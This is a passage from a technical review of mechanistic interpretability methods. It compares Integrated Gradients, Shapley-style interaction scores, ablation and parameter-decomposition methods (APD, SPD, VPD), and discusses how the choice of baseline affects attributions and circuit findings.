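Duplicate-token and induction heads both detect that "John" has already appeared, so it makes sense that one can stand in for the other. S-inhibition heads depend on an earlier head for this information, which they use to turn attention away from "John". Name movers, which copy the answer, show both kinds of joint effect.

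Some heads seemed useless when restored alone. With the other nine heads at their averages, restoring head 10.0 reduced the model's preference for the right name by 0.24, but restoring it in the most favourable context increased that preference by 0.78. Aghilar and colleagues conclude that measuring one head at a time misses such heads. But this experiment restored a single head, and *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proves that restoring components can't recover complete AND gates, while corrupting them can't recover complete OR gates. Ablating head 10.0 in the intact model might therefore have revealed its role without measuring pairs. The synergy scores should also be treated with some caution because each is a maximum over 256 contexts, which can be large even if the pair has almost no joint effect in most of them.

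Aghilar and colleagues also prove that pair scores can be misleading. Their example is the XOR of three random bits, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Knowing two of the bits doesn't help predict the result, so the whole effect belongs to the triple. Indices with a separate entry for the triple give every pair a score of zero. Other indices spread the effect over the pairs as scores of $1/4$ or $-1/4$, which look like ordinary pairwise effects.

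### Pairs of query and key features

In attention, a pairwise decomposition comes almost for free. To decide how much to read from an earlier word, an attention head computes a *query* vector at the current word and a *key* vector at the earlier one, and multiplies them to get a score. Each vector is a linear function of the activations at its word. If a sparse autoencoder has split these activations into features, the score is

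$$\sum_i\sum_j z_i\,z'_j\,s_{ij} + \text{bias terms},$$

where $z_i$ and $z'_j$ are the activations of the features at the two words. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) computes the numbers $s_{ij}$ directly from the weights. Each term in the double sum is the synergy of one query feature and one key feature with a baseline of zero, so there is no integral to approximate. The part of the activations that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct adds further terms of the same kind.

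*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) applied this decomposition to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt was "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". An earlier graph of the computation had shown only that the model copied "Sally" from the first sentence. The pairwise terms showed that the heads attended to that word because they attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular.

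To check this, Kamath and colleagues selected 3 to 10 per cent of the model's heads and removed the "name of aunt or uncle" feature from "Sally" only when computing those heads' attention scores. The model then stopped copying and predicted common names for aunts instead. This intervention supports the explanation better than the decomposition alone, because a sum can be exact without its terms being meaningful.

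With "Aunt Mary Sue" in the prompt, two pairs of features contributed to the attention score. The "Mary" feature at the current word matched the "word after Mary" feature at the earlier one, and the aunt-or-uncle features matched each other, while the cross terms were weak. A list with one score per feature couldn't have shown which features matched. But the decomposition doesn't fully explain where a head attends, because a word with a high score still gets little attention if another word scores much higher.

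*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) looks for the matched directions without an autoencoder. It compares the covariance between queries and keys that share a property with the covariance between those that don't. The main directions of the difference show where the queries and the keys each encode that property.

### Interactions along a chain

Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026) study a different kind of interaction in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*. They score chains of neurons that run from an input to the output, with one neuron in each layer. To score a chain, they move the input in a straight line from the baseline, multiply the derivatives along the chain at each point, and integrate the product along the line. The scores of all chains through a neuron add up to its conductance.

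Scoring chains individually can reveal effects that cancel. In a network that reads handwritten digits, Liu and colleagues examined a neuron that was active on images of the digit 3 but contributed little to that answer. They scored all 16,384 chains from the neuron to the output and found strong positive and negative contributions that nearly cancelled.

Such a score doesn't measure a joint effect in the sense used above. In a purely linear network, every chain with nonzero weights has a nonzero score, but no two inputs have a joint effect because all second derivatives are zero. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) uses second derivatives inside networks to correct estimates of single patches, not to score pairs.

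### What pairwise scores cost

GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs. Ablating every pair once is feasible, but running every combination of heads, as Aghilar and colleagues did for ten heads, would take more than $10^{43}$ runs. Scoring the joint effect of every pair of upstream features on each downstream feature is also hard. Two layers of 1,000 features have a million edges between them, but about 500 million combinations of one downstream feature with a pair of upstream ones.

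One advantage of second derivatives is that a computer can calculate many of them in parallel. When Janizek and colleagues compared running times on networks with 5, 50 and 500 inputs, Integrated Hessians was slower than other methods for few inputs but scaled better. For 500 inputs and 1,000 samples, they estimated that the Shapley interaction index would take 1,000 hours, even with only 200 random samples for each estimate.

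Other researchers score only some of the pairs. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) works with 24,576 features, which gives about 604 million pairs of a query and a key feature. For each output feature, it keeps the 100 key features that contribute most and the 100 query features that best match each of them. It then attaches a multiplier of 1 to each of these 10,000 pairs and ranks the pairs by the gradient with respect to their multipliers. A first derivative is enough because a single variable, the multiplier, represents each pair.

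Dhamdhere and colleagues use IG to choose the most influential words in a text and compute the Shapley-Taylor index only for those words. That works if components with strong joint effects also have large first-order shares. In the XOR example, both shares are zero, so this filter would discard the pair before measuring its joint effect.

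## The case for interventions as the standard

Ablation would detect both components of XOR, because resetting either one changes the output from 0 to 1. Many circuit researchers hold that a component matters to the extent that changing it changes the output. Anyone can check an ablation score by running the network again. Researchers usually test a finished circuit by ablation anyway, so it seems natural to use ablation effects as scores from the start. However, these effects generally don't add up to the total change in $F$, so using them means giving up completeness.

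### The argument over completeness

When Apollo Research published its argument for IG in 2024, one commenter saw no reason to care about the derivative at the baseline. The derivative of OR, for example, falls from 1 to 0 along the straight line, so three quarters of each component's score comes from the half of the line nearer the baseline. Someone who wants to know what the network is doing on this input may find that half irrelevant.

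The commenter also saw no need for completeness and thought no sensible method could provide it. They said the same of dividing credit in general, for example among the people who made a decision. One of the post's authors tentatively replied that attributions should be normalised, because unbounded numbers hardly seem like attributions.

The reply is convincing if the aim is to say what fraction of an activation came from each source, because saying that a third of it came from one head means little unless the fractions add up to one. But an ablation effect is meaningful without normalisation, since it is the difference between two outputs that the network computes.

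They also disagreed about how much computation each method takes. The author conceded that ablation takes less for a single pair of features, because it needs one run, while IG needs a gradient at every point on the line. The case for IG rests on Apollo Research's estimate that ablating all pairs between two layers of $d$ features takes $d^2$ runs. That estimate holds only if we want each edge's effect on the network's final output. If we only want the effect on the downstream features, which is what IG divides up, we can reset one upstream feature at a time and read off the change in all $d$ downstream features at once, so ablation also needs only $d$ runs.

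### Why ablation effects don't add up

Let $D_j$ be the drop in $F$ when component $j$ goes back to its baseline and the others keep their actual values. By the fundamental theorem of calculus,

$$D_j = F(z) - F(z_1,\dots,b_j,\dots,z_d) = \int_{b_j}^{z_j}\frac{\partial F}{\partial z_j}(z_1,\dots,t,\dots,z_d)\,dt.$$

An ablation effect is therefore also an integral of gradients. It equals the share that component $j$ gets on a path where $j$ moves after every other component. Completeness holds along any single path, but only one component can move last, so $D_1$ and $D_2$ come from different paths.

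For two components that go from 0 to 1, adding the effects gives

$$D_1 + D_2 = \underbrace{F(1,1) - F(0,0)}_{\text{total}} + \underbrace{F(1,1) - F(1,0) - F(0,1) + F(0,0)}_{\text{mixed difference}}.$$

For AND, the total and the mixed difference are both 1, and each ablation has an effect of 1, so the two effects sum to 2. For OR, the mixed difference is $-1$, which cancels the total of 1, and both ablation effects are zero. Whenever the mixed difference isn't zero, no method can satisfy completeness and also match both ablations.

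IG can disagree with ablation even when the mixed difference is zero. For example, $F = z_1^2z_2 - z_1z_2^2$ is zero at all four corners of the unit square, so ablating either component leaves $F$ unchanged. IG still attributes $1/3$ to the first component and $-1/3$ to the second, because $F$ has joint effects inside the square that cancel at its corners.

With more components, the gap can grow. Ablating component $j$ removes the synergy of every group that contains $j$, so $D_j = \sum_{S \ni j}\phi_S(z)$. Adding up the effects counts a pair's synergy twice and a triple's three times, and hence

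$$\sum_j D_j - \bigl(F(z) - F(b)\bigr) = \sum_{|S| \ge 2}(|S| - 1)\,\phi_S(z).$$

When the output is the AND of ten components that are all on, ablating any one of them changes the output by 1. The ten effects therefore add up to 10, although ablating all ten together changes the output by only 1.

We can also switch on one component while the rest stay at the baseline. For two components, these effects add up to the total *minus* the mixed difference. Averaging each component's effects from the two experiments therefore restores completeness, and the average is the Shapley value. For AND, removing a component has an effect of 1 and switching it on alone has an effect of 0, so its Shapley value is $1/2$. Someone who judges components by interventions would rather report the 1 and the 0, since no single experiment on this gate gives $1/2$.

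Ablation effects violate only one of the four shared axioms, completeness. They depend only on $F$, are linear in it, and are zero for a component on which $F$ doesn't depend. They also satisfy non-decreasing positivity, because restoring an ablated component is the last step of a monotone path. So one can reject IG in favour of ablation and still accept nearly everything the uniqueness theorems assume.

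### An impossibility theorem

A theorem by Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) seems to strengthen the case against completeness. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* proves that any complete and linear method can fail to improve on random guessing when someone uses it to infer a model's behaviour. IG is complete and linear, and so is SHAP, which applies the Shapley value to a model's inputs.

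"Random guessing" has a precise meaning here. Suppose a researcher sees only the attributions and has to decide whether the output would rise or fall if $z_j$ increased slightly. The test's sensitivity is how often it answers "rise" when that is true, and its specificity is how often it answers "fall" when *that* is true, each taken for the least favourable model. A biased coin that lands on "rise" with probability $p$ has sensitivity $p$ and specificity $1 - p$. The theorem states that no test based on the attributions does better than this:

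$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

Besides completeness and linearity, the theorem requires a moderately rich class of models, a condition that neural networks easily meet. The proof uses additive models, which have a separate term for each component. A simple version has one component, with a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 1. One model computes $f(x) = x$. Another rises from 0 to 1.1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 0.9, then falls with a slope of $-1$, passing through 1 at $x = 1$. Completeness forces an attribution of 1 in both cases. A test based on this attribution must therefore return "rise" with the same probability $p$ for both models, so its sensitivity is at most $p$ and its specificity at most $1 - p$. With more components, the axioms still fix each share as the change in that component's own term, so the same argument works. The argument requires a baseline outside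 the region that the question is about, so that the function can change direction between the two.

Bilodeau and colleagues apply the result to several uses of attribution, including finding spurious features and advising people on what to change to get a different decision from a model.

Nobody seems to have published a reply to the theorem, but defenders of IG could make two good ones. The first is that the theorem describes the worst case and doesn't show how often trained networks behave this way. The second, more important reply is that ablation fails on the same construction. Resetting $x$ to 0 lowers the output by 1 in both models, so the ablation effect is the same for both. In any additive model, the attribution equals the ablation effect. The theorem is therefore no reason to prefer ablation to IG with the same baseline.

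This is a reason to choose an intervention that fits the question. To find out whether the output rises when $x$ increases slightly, one can increase $x$ slightly and see whether it does. Bilodeau and colleagues draw this conclusion themselves, arguing that for a specific task, evaluating the model repeatedly can work better than more complex attribution methods.

### Splitting the weights into mechanisms

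Some of the researchers who used IG to develop the Local Interaction Basis later moved towards ablation in three steps. The first was *attribution-based parameter decomposition* (APD), from *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. APD treats all of a network's weights as one vector $\theta$ and splits it into a sum, $\theta = P_1 + \dots + P_C$, so that each input needs only a few of the parts. Each part should be one of the network's mechanisms and should be simple, spanning few layers and few directions within a layer.

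The paper defines vectors as "not needed" if removing them, wholly or partly and in any combination, leaves the output unchanged. Only testing the removal of all of them at once would be too weak, because someone could fill the list with specialist networks unrelated to the original and add one last vector to make the sum come out right. A single specialist would then be enough for each input, but the output would change if only some of the other vectors were removed.

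Checking every combination would take far too many runs, so APD estimates the effect of removing $P_c$ with a gradient:

$$A_c(x) = \sqrt{\frac1m\sum_{o=1}^m\bigl(\nabla_\theta f_o(x)\cdot P_c\bigr)^2},$$

where $f_1, \dots, f_m$ are the network's outputs. This is attribution patching applied to weights instead of activations. In each training step, APD keeps the vectors with the highest scores and trains them to reproduce the network's output without the others.

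APD worked on toy networks whose mechanisms the researchers knew. One network passes 40 features through a layer with 10 dimensions. The vectors that APD found pointed in almost exactly the right direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.996, but were about 6 per cent too short. In a network that computes 100 functions with only 50 neurons, APD found a vector for each function, although some vectors also contained part of a second one.

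APD needed careful tuning, possibly because its gradient attributions were inaccurate, according to its paper. These attributions are first-order estimates, which are unreliable where attention is saturated, with weights close to 0 or 1. The proposed remedies included IG and masks learned separately for each input, and the next method used masks.

### Importance as resistance to ablation

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, argue that wrong attributions are especially harmful in a method like APD. If a score is wrong, training adjusts the wrong vector to explain the input, and systematic errors distort the whole decomposition.

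Their method, SPD, splits each weight matrix into pieces of rank one:

$$W \approx \sum_c U_cV_c^\top.$$

Each piece reads the layer's activations along one direction, $V_c$, and writes the result along another, $U_c$. For each input $x$, small auxiliary networks predict each piece's *causal importance* $g_c(x)$, a number between 0 and 1. SPD then multiplies each piece by a random number $m_c$, drawn uniformly between $g_c(x)$ and 1, and trains the resulting network to give the same output as the original. The output should therefore stay the same when a piece with importance 0 is ablated by any amount, or when one with importance 0.95 is reduced by up to 5 per cent. If every importance were 1, the output would always match because no piece would be ablated, so SPD also penalises high importances.

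SPD's rule and single ablations score the inputs of OR differently. When both inputs are 1, AND computes $m_1m_2$, which stays at 1 only if both masks do, so both inputs have importance 1. OR computes $1 - (1-m_1)(1-m_2)$, which stays at 1 as long as either mask does, so the penalty is lowest when one input has importance 1 and the other 0. Single ablations give both inputs of OR a score of zero, which would suggest that the network needs neither. SPD's rule correctly keeps one of them, but its choice between two identical inputs is arbitrary, so it violates symmetry. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey similarly note that importance in their sense differs from causal dependence, because a piece can be important even though the output doesn't depend on it if the network repairs itself after an ablation.

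SPD did better than APD on the toy networks. On the one with 40 features, the pieces it found had a cosine similarity of 1.000 with the correct ones, and their lengths were within about 1 per cent of the correct lengths. SPD also found the right pieces after the researchers inserted an extra matrix that leaves the activations unchanged, whereas APD failed. In networks with several layers, however, SPD's results varied with the random seed.

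The two methods gave different results for the network with 100 functions. APD split the network's output matrix into roughly one component per function. SPD found 50 pieces that the network seems to use together on every input, which suggests a single mechanism. Bushnaq and colleagues think SPD's result is correct, but they attribute APD's mistake to a badly chosen setting, the number of vectors allowed to be active at once. SPD both removed this setting and replaced the gradients, so its success doesn't show how much of APD's trouble came from gradient error.

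### Ablations chosen by an adversary

Random masks can easily miss a harmful combination when there are thousands of pieces. The third method, VPD, therefore also searches for the worst permitted masks by gradient ascent and trains the pieces to withstand those too. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) applies VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. About 10,000 pieces remained in use after training, and the model needed an average of 205 of them at each position in a text.

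Keeping only the needed pieces raised the model's prediction loss from 2.71 to 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12 per cent of its training. With random masks the loss was 2.84. The adversary did much more damage. After 20 steps of search, the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83, and after 320 steps it was 40.2. So removing certain combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces drastically changes the model's predictions.

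Some of the importances are therefore wrong by the strict definition. The researchers want more robustness than this but doubt that complete robustness is desirable, because an adversary can add up tiny amounts of noise from many pieces that play no real part in the computation. They have no firm rule for how much robustness is enough, but suggest that a decomposition should withstand the ablations people are likely to perform with it.

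One of their examples bears on how to test circuits. In the sentence "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". The researchers first looked for the smallest set of pieces that still predicts "her" when everything else is removed. They found a set of six, which raised the probability to 0.895. Some of the six carry the information that the princess is female, and others respond to the verb and make a pronoun more likely. This result doesn't show that the full model uses only these six pieces to predict "her".

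But when an adversary could choose how much of the other pieces to remove, four steps of search pushed the probability below 0.0005. A set trained to withstand such attacks had 150 pieces and kept the probability at 0.443. The researchers conclude that the six pieces are sufficient for the prediction but give a misleading account of how the model makes it, because they leave out pathways that favour other words and whatever normally suppresses those pathways. The researchers expect the same problem in much of the earlier work on circuits. For example, Arora and colleagues' test of their neuron circuits sets all the other neurons to their averages at once, so it can't rule the problem out.

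VPD uses ablation to decide which pieces belong in a circuit, but it still uses gradients to measure how strongly one piece acts on another. If $a_c$ is what piece $c$ reads from the activations, the edge from $c'$ to $c$ is

$$\mathrm{attr}(c' \to c) = \left(\frac{\partial a_c}{\partial a_{c'}}\right)^{\!*} a_{c'}\,g_{c'}.$$

The star means that the gradient covers only the direct route, not routes through other pieces. Apart from the importance $g_{c'}$, this is the activation times the gradient, the same formula as the shortcut for ReLU layers. Bushnaq and colleagues warn that this formula tends to underestimate the effect of ablation where attention is saturated. But they confirm one important link by intervention. When they remove the piece with the largest attribution to "her", the model's top prediction changes to "his".

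### Reference values and redundancy

Ablation, like IG, requires a choice of baseline, because "changing the component" has no definite meaning until we specify its new value. Suppose a downstream neuron computes $(z - \tfrac12)^2$ and the actual value of $z$ is 1. Setting $z$ to zero leaves the output at $1/4$, so $z$ seems not to matter. Setting it to an average of $1/2$ lowers the output to 0. IG would give the same two answers, so this example doesn't favour IG over ablation.

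VPD still uses a baseline of zero, although the VPD paper states that its method avoids choosing a baseline by working on weights instead of activations. Multiplying the piece $U_cV_c^\top$ by $m_c$ has the same effect as multiplying its activation $a_c$ by $m_c$, so removing the piece completely sets that activation to zero. Zero is a reasonable baseline here because the pieces add up to the original matrix and ablation leaves one term out of the sum. However, a piece that is active on nearly every input might look quite different if its activation were set to its average instead.

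Single ablations also miss redundant components, such as the two inputs of OR or an attention head with a backup. Testing combinations solves this, but $n$ components have $2^n$ combinations, and researchers must then condense the results into usable scores. SPD and VPD keep enough components to preserve the output and may choose arbitrarily between equivalent ones. Researchers could instead treat equivalent components alike by averaging each component's effect over all combinations of the others. If every combination has equal weight, each factor of $z_1z_2z_3$ gets $1/4$, because the other two are both on in one of four combinations, and the scores add up to $3/4$. If each combination is weighted by the probability that it comes before the component when components are added in random order, each factor gets $1/3$ and the scores add up to 1. This second average is the Shapley value, which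 is made up entirely of intervention effects and also satisfies completeness.

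## Where the views part: the choice of baseline

The axioms restrict how a method divides $F(z) - F(b)$, but not which baseline $b$ it uses. Economists had no reason to worry about this in cost sharing, because any agent could demand nothing, but a hidden layer has no such natural starting point.

### One neuron, several answers

Take the neuron $F = \mathrm{ReLU}(z_1 + z_2 - 1)$ with actual values $(1,1)$, where its activation is 1. IG gives the following shares:

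| Baseline | $z_1$ | $z_2$ | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(0,0)$, bias left in place | 1/2 | 1/2 | none |
| $(0,0)$, bias also starting at zero | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| $(1,0)$, bias left in place | 0 | 1 | none |

The first row is the earlier result for this neuron. The second row treats the bias as a third variable, as the Local Interaction Basis does, so the shares are the three terms of the neuron's weighted sum. In the third row, $z_1$ stays constant, so $z_2$ gets the whole change.

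Each row adds up to 1 and satisfies the axioms that single out IG, so the axioms don't determine which row to use. Sarpong and Commey make the same change of baseline for the product $z_1z_2$, which changes the shares from $(1/2, 1/2)$ to $(0, 1)$. They consider both results valid because each is the answer to a different comparison question.

### Zero, the mean and a counterfactual

Zero makes most sense as a baseline for components where it means a feature is absent. Lundstrom and colleagues set neurons to zero in their pruning experiments because a ReLU neuron at zero indicates that its feature isn't present. The same reasoning applies to the features of a sparse autoencoder, but not to the output of an attention head. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* calls zero an arbitrary value for a component's activation.

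If you add a constant to every activation in a layer and correct for it in the next layer's biases, the network still computes the same function, but "zero" now means a different state. Anyone who wants attributions to be independent of such details has reason to be wary of a zero baseline in a layer where zero has no special role. The mean doesn't have this problem, because it shifts along with the activations.

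A zero baseline also gives no credit to a component whose value is zero. Lundstrom and colleagues describe the equivalent problem for images: with a black baseline, the black pixels of a blackbird get no credit, even if they help the network recognise it. For an example inside a network, let $F = \mathrm{ReLU}(z_2 - z_1)$, and suppose both inputs normally equal 1. If $z_1$ drops to 0, the downstream neuron switches on. A zero baseline gives all the credit to $z_2$, although $z_2$ still has its usual value, whereas a baseline of the usual values gives all the credit to $z_1$.

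The mean therefore suits a researcher who wants to know what is unusual about an input. But the mean state may never occur. If exactly one of two features is active on every input, each equally often, the mean is $(1/2, 1/2)$. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) raises this concern about models of physical systems, where a "null" state is ambiguous too. It suggests other baselines for weather models, such as the average for the time of year or another forecast.

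A counterfactual baseline uses the activations from a run on another input, as activation patching does. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) chose this approach for *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, partly because components then take only values they would really have on some input. They add that the counterfactual largely defines the task. In the earlier example of completing a sentence with "Mary" instead of "John", replacing a name with a random one would give a circuit for preferring the right name to a random name, rather than for producing the right name in the first place. Any component with the same activation on both inputs, like $z_1$ in the third row of the table, gets no credit.

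### Adding up across layers

Most components in a circuit are downstream of one layer and upstream of another. The attributions on the edges into such a component add up to $F(z) - F(b)$, where $b$ is the baseline of the upstream layer. When we attribute a downstream quantity to this component, we measure the component's change as $F(z) - c$, where $c$ is its own baseline. The two changes are equal only if $c = F(b)$.

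If every layer uses its mean as the baseline, a neuron's baseline generally differs from its value when its inputs are at their baselines. Suppose $(z_1, z_2)$ takes the values $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$ equally often. The neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(z_1 + z_2 - 1)$ is 1 at $(1,1)$ and 0 otherwise, so its mean is $1/4$. But at the mean of its inputs, $(1/2, 1/2)$, its value is 0. When both inputs are 1, the edges into the neuron therefore account for a change of 1 in its value, while the edges out of it account for the effect of a change of only $3/4$. This mismatch doesn't occur in a linear layer, because the mean of the output equals the output at the mean input.

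A baseline of zero causes the same problem whenever a layer maps zero to a nonzero value. When its inputs are zero, a sigmoid neuron without a bias outputs $1/2$, and a ReLU neuron with a positive bias outputs that bias. Bushnaq and colleagues avoid this with their bias coordinate, which makes each layer return zero for an input of zero. The drawback is the shares in the second row of the table.

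With a counterfactual input, the totals always match, because the network computes each layer's baseline from the one below. One could do the same with the mean by averaging only in the first layer and computing the later baselines from that average, but they would no longer be means.

### A distribution of baselines

Instead of settling on one baseline, researchers can draw many and average the results:

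$$\mathrm{EG}_j(z, F) = \mathbb{E}_B\bigl[\mathrm{IG}_j(z, B, F)\bigr].$$

Here $B$ is a random baseline, usually the activations on a random input from the dataset. This method, *expected gradients*, need not take much more compute than IG. Sarpong and Commey give a version that draws a baseline and a point on the line together, so each sample needs only one gradient.

*FRInGe* (2026) reviews other attempts to make the baseline less arbitrary. In one study from particle physics, averaging over background events gave more meaningful attributions than a baseline of zero. *FRInGe* itself chooses a reference from the model's possible predictions, which avoids having to pick a reference input but still requires picking a reference prediction.

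Suppose the baseline for the neuron above is drawn uniformly from the four input states. IG gives $(1/2, 1/2)$ from $(0,0)$, $(0,1)$ from $(1,0)$, $(1,0)$ from $(0,1)$, and $(0,0)$ from $(1,1)$. The average is $3/8$ for each input. These shares sum to $3/4$, which is the neuron's activation minus its mean. The totals now match across layers because, in every draw, the network computes the neuron's baseline from its inputs' baseline.

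Lundstrom and colleagues adapted the axioms to a distribution of baselines. Four carry over directly, and the other four need a new form.

| Axiom | Form for a random baseline $B$ |
|---|---|
| Implementation invariance, linearity, dummy, affine scale invariance | unchanged |
| Completeness | the shares add up to $F(z) - \mathbb{E}[F(B)]$ |
| Sensitivity(a) | if only component $j$ ever differs from its actual value and $\mathbb{E}[F(B)] \neq F(z)$, the share of $j$ isn't zero |
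| Symmetry preservation | two components that are symmetric in $F$ and have the same actual value get equal shares, provided that swapping their baseline values leaves the distribution of $B$ unchanged |
| Non-decreasing positivity | no share is negative if $F$ is non-decreasing from every possible baseline to $z$ |

They prove that expected gradients satisfies all eight axioms. Averaging Shapley values over the same baselines also satisfies them.

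Non-decreasing positivity, the axiom that made Friedman's theorem hold for networks, is much weaker in this form. If $F$ is strictly increasing in every component, the axiom applies only when no possible baseline exceeds $z$ in any component. With baselines drawn from the dataset, very few inputs would meet this condition.

### Averaging over a dataset

A circuit usually needs one score for each edge, whereas IG gives one for each edge on each input. Averaging over inputs lets positive and negative attributions cancel. If $z$ and the baseline $b$ are drawn independently from the same data, every component's average share is zero for any $F$, because reversing the straight line between them changes the sign of every IG share and both orders are equally likely. With the mean as the baseline, the average shares are also zero for any linear function.

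The root mean square that Bushnaq and colleagues use avoids this, but the resulting scores no longer satisfy completeness. Suppose a neuron's two inputs have shares of $(1, 0)$ on one data point and $(0, 1)$ on another. Each input's root mean square is about 0.71, so the scores sum to 1.41, although the shares sum to 1 on each data point. Linearity also fails, since $F$ and $-F$ get the same scores. The uniqueness theorems therefore justify the attributions on each data point but not the edge weights in the final graph.

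For transformers, their formula sums an upstream feature's attributions over all positions in the text before squaring, so a feature that raises the downstream activation at one word and lowers it equally at another can still score zero.

The choice of average can greatly change a circuit. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, used EAP-IG with counterfactual prompts on a one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. The task was to complete a date range with a later year than the one given. Adding up each edge's scores over the prompts gave a circuit of 16 edges, and taking the median gave one of 10. The overlaps they report imply that the two circuits share at most three edges.

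### How far results move

Méloux and colleagues also varied the baseline and kept the rest of the method fixed. On the date task, all 16 edges found with counterfactual prompts were among the 28 found with mean activations. On subject-verb agreement, the two circuits had 24 edges in common out of 25. The way they computed the mean, however, made a large difference. Taking a separate mean at each position in the prompt gave a circuit of 33 edges on the date task, only 14 of which were among the 28. When the task was to choose between two names, the circuits for the two kinds of mean had six and seven edges and shared just two. These last two circuits were poor, though, giving a different answer from the full model on more than 70 per cent of prompts.

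In *MIB*, Mueller and colleagues compared baselines for edge attribution patching by how well circuits of many sizes reproduced the model's behaviour. Their score is 0 for a perfect match and about 0.7 for random circuits. Counterfactual baselines did better than mean baselines for every model and task. The gap was large for choosing names in GPT-2 Small (0.03 against 0.29) and small for hard science questions in Llama 3.1 8B (0.18 against 0.20). In some cases they also tried "optimal" baselines, which are constants trained to harm the model as little as possible, and the results were closer to those for the mean baselines than to those for the counterfactual ones.

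They had expected counterfactuals to score best, partly because the test also replaced everything outside the circuit with counterfactual activations. Another of their tests avoids this problem by using a small model trained to contain a known circuit. It measures how well each method's scores separate the circuit's edges from the rest. The mean baseline scored 0.78 and the counterfactual 0.73, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. This is only one model, but it suggests that much of the counterfactual's advantage came from being tested with counterfactual activations.

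*Back to the Baseline* (2025) proves that a similar bias affects tests that delete inputs. For a linear model, IG is among the best methods when the test sets deleted inputs to zero. When the test replaces them with uniform noise, the best methods are the plain gradient and a smoothed version of it.

Finished circuits also vary in how well they withstand a change of baseline. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) looked for circuits that complete the documentation of computer code, replacing all edges outside the circuit with counterfactual activations. With mean activations instead, two of the circuits fell to zero accuracy, while a third still scored 0.92.

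Other findings hardly changed with the baseline. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* ablated circuits in five models on six tasks, once with zeros and once with means. The drops in accuracy from the two ablations correlated at 0.97 for circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks, and at 0.80 to 0.86 for circuits of neurons at the same setting. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied models that had learned from examples in the prompt to add one to every sum. Ablating a few attention heads made the models return to ordinary addition, whether the replacement was zero, a mean or a value specific to each prompt.

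The difference is probably due to how much of the network the researchers replaced. The last two studies ablated only a small group of components, whereas *Circuit Condensation* kept a small circuit and replaced almost everything else. It reports that circuits which survive a change of baseline generally keep most of the network. If this explanation is right, the baseline matters most when researchers test whether a small circuit is sufficient by itself.

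A change of baseline can also affect whether a small effect seems real. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) asked whether language models use different circuits to copy common and rare words. With counterfactual replacements, the edges found for one range of word frequencies helped accuracy by 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points more within that range than elsewhere, a statistically significant difference. The difference was at most 1.2 points with zeros and was not significant with means.

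Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the small advantage was an artefact of the counterfactual replacements. Their results support this only weakly. With zero replacements, the three largest models gained almost nothing from the extra edges on any words, so a large gap was hardly possible. With mean replacements, the estimated gap in those models was larger, at about 5 to 7 points, but too noisy to be significant.

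### Matching the baseline to the question

Many of these researchers see the baseline as part of the question an attribution answers. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* describes IG's explicit baseline as an advantage because it makes that question clear. On this view, the rows of the first table don't contradict each other. Someone who asks why the neuron is on now, when it was off on an input with only $z_1$ active, should use $(1,0)$ as the baseline and give $z_2$ all the credit.

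This is good advice when a researcher has a specific comparison in mind. A counterfactual baseline then has two further advantages, since the network can reach it and totals match across layers. But a question rarely determines a single baseline. Someone who asks how a prompt differs from an average one has no obvious reason to prefer a mean for each position to a mean over all positions, and the two can give quite different circuits. Méloux and colleagues had a similar problem when they made counterfactuals by adding noise to a prompt. The circuits in GPT-2 Small changed with the strength of the noise, and no strength was the natural choice.

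Some projects also have no specific comparison to make. Bushnaq and colleagues wanted a map of all the connections in a network that could be used on any input. A distribution of baselines from the dataset seems most defensible here, because it requires no special state and keeps the totals consistent. The map still depends on the dataset, and its scores must be averaged in a way that doesn't let positive and negative values cancel.

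Méloux and colleagues recommend varying the counterfactual and reporting how the circuit changes. A researcher could do this with every baseline that fits the question equally well. Edges that appear every time are the best candidates for the answer, and the others may depend on a choice the researcher can't justify.

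## Where the views part: agreement with interventions

Researchers can check an attribution by intervening on the network, whatever axioms they accept, but different checks test different things. A method can rank components correctly and still get the sizes of their effects wrong. Scores that predict the effect of changing one component may also fail to predict the effect of changing many together.

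### Saturation, redistribution and cancellation

Saturation is the simplest reason for a gradient to miss an effect. In the earlier example $F = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - z)$, with $z = 2$ and a baseline of 0, the gradient is 0, so attribution patching predicts that resetting $z$ to 0 leaves $F$ unchanged. IG and ablation both give the correct effect, 1.

Attention can saturate too. A softmax turns an attention head's scores for the earlier words into weights that add up to 1, by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Suppose a head reads from two words, one with a score of 5 and a value of 1, the other with a score of 0 and a value of 0. Its output is 0.993. Resetting the higher score to 0 lowers the output by 0.49, but the gradient estimate of the drop is only 0.03.

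If we add another word with a score of 5 and a value of 1, resetting one of the two high scores lowers the output by only 0.003, because the softmax redistributes the weight to the other word. Resetting both lowers it by 0.33. The gradient estimate for each score is 0.008, which is more than the effect of resetting one score but far less than half the effect of resetting both. IG moves both scores together and gives each 0.165. This example favors path methods, because neither gradients nor single ablations show how much the head depends on the pair. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) introduced GIM, which changes how gradients pass back through the softmax to compensate for redistribution.

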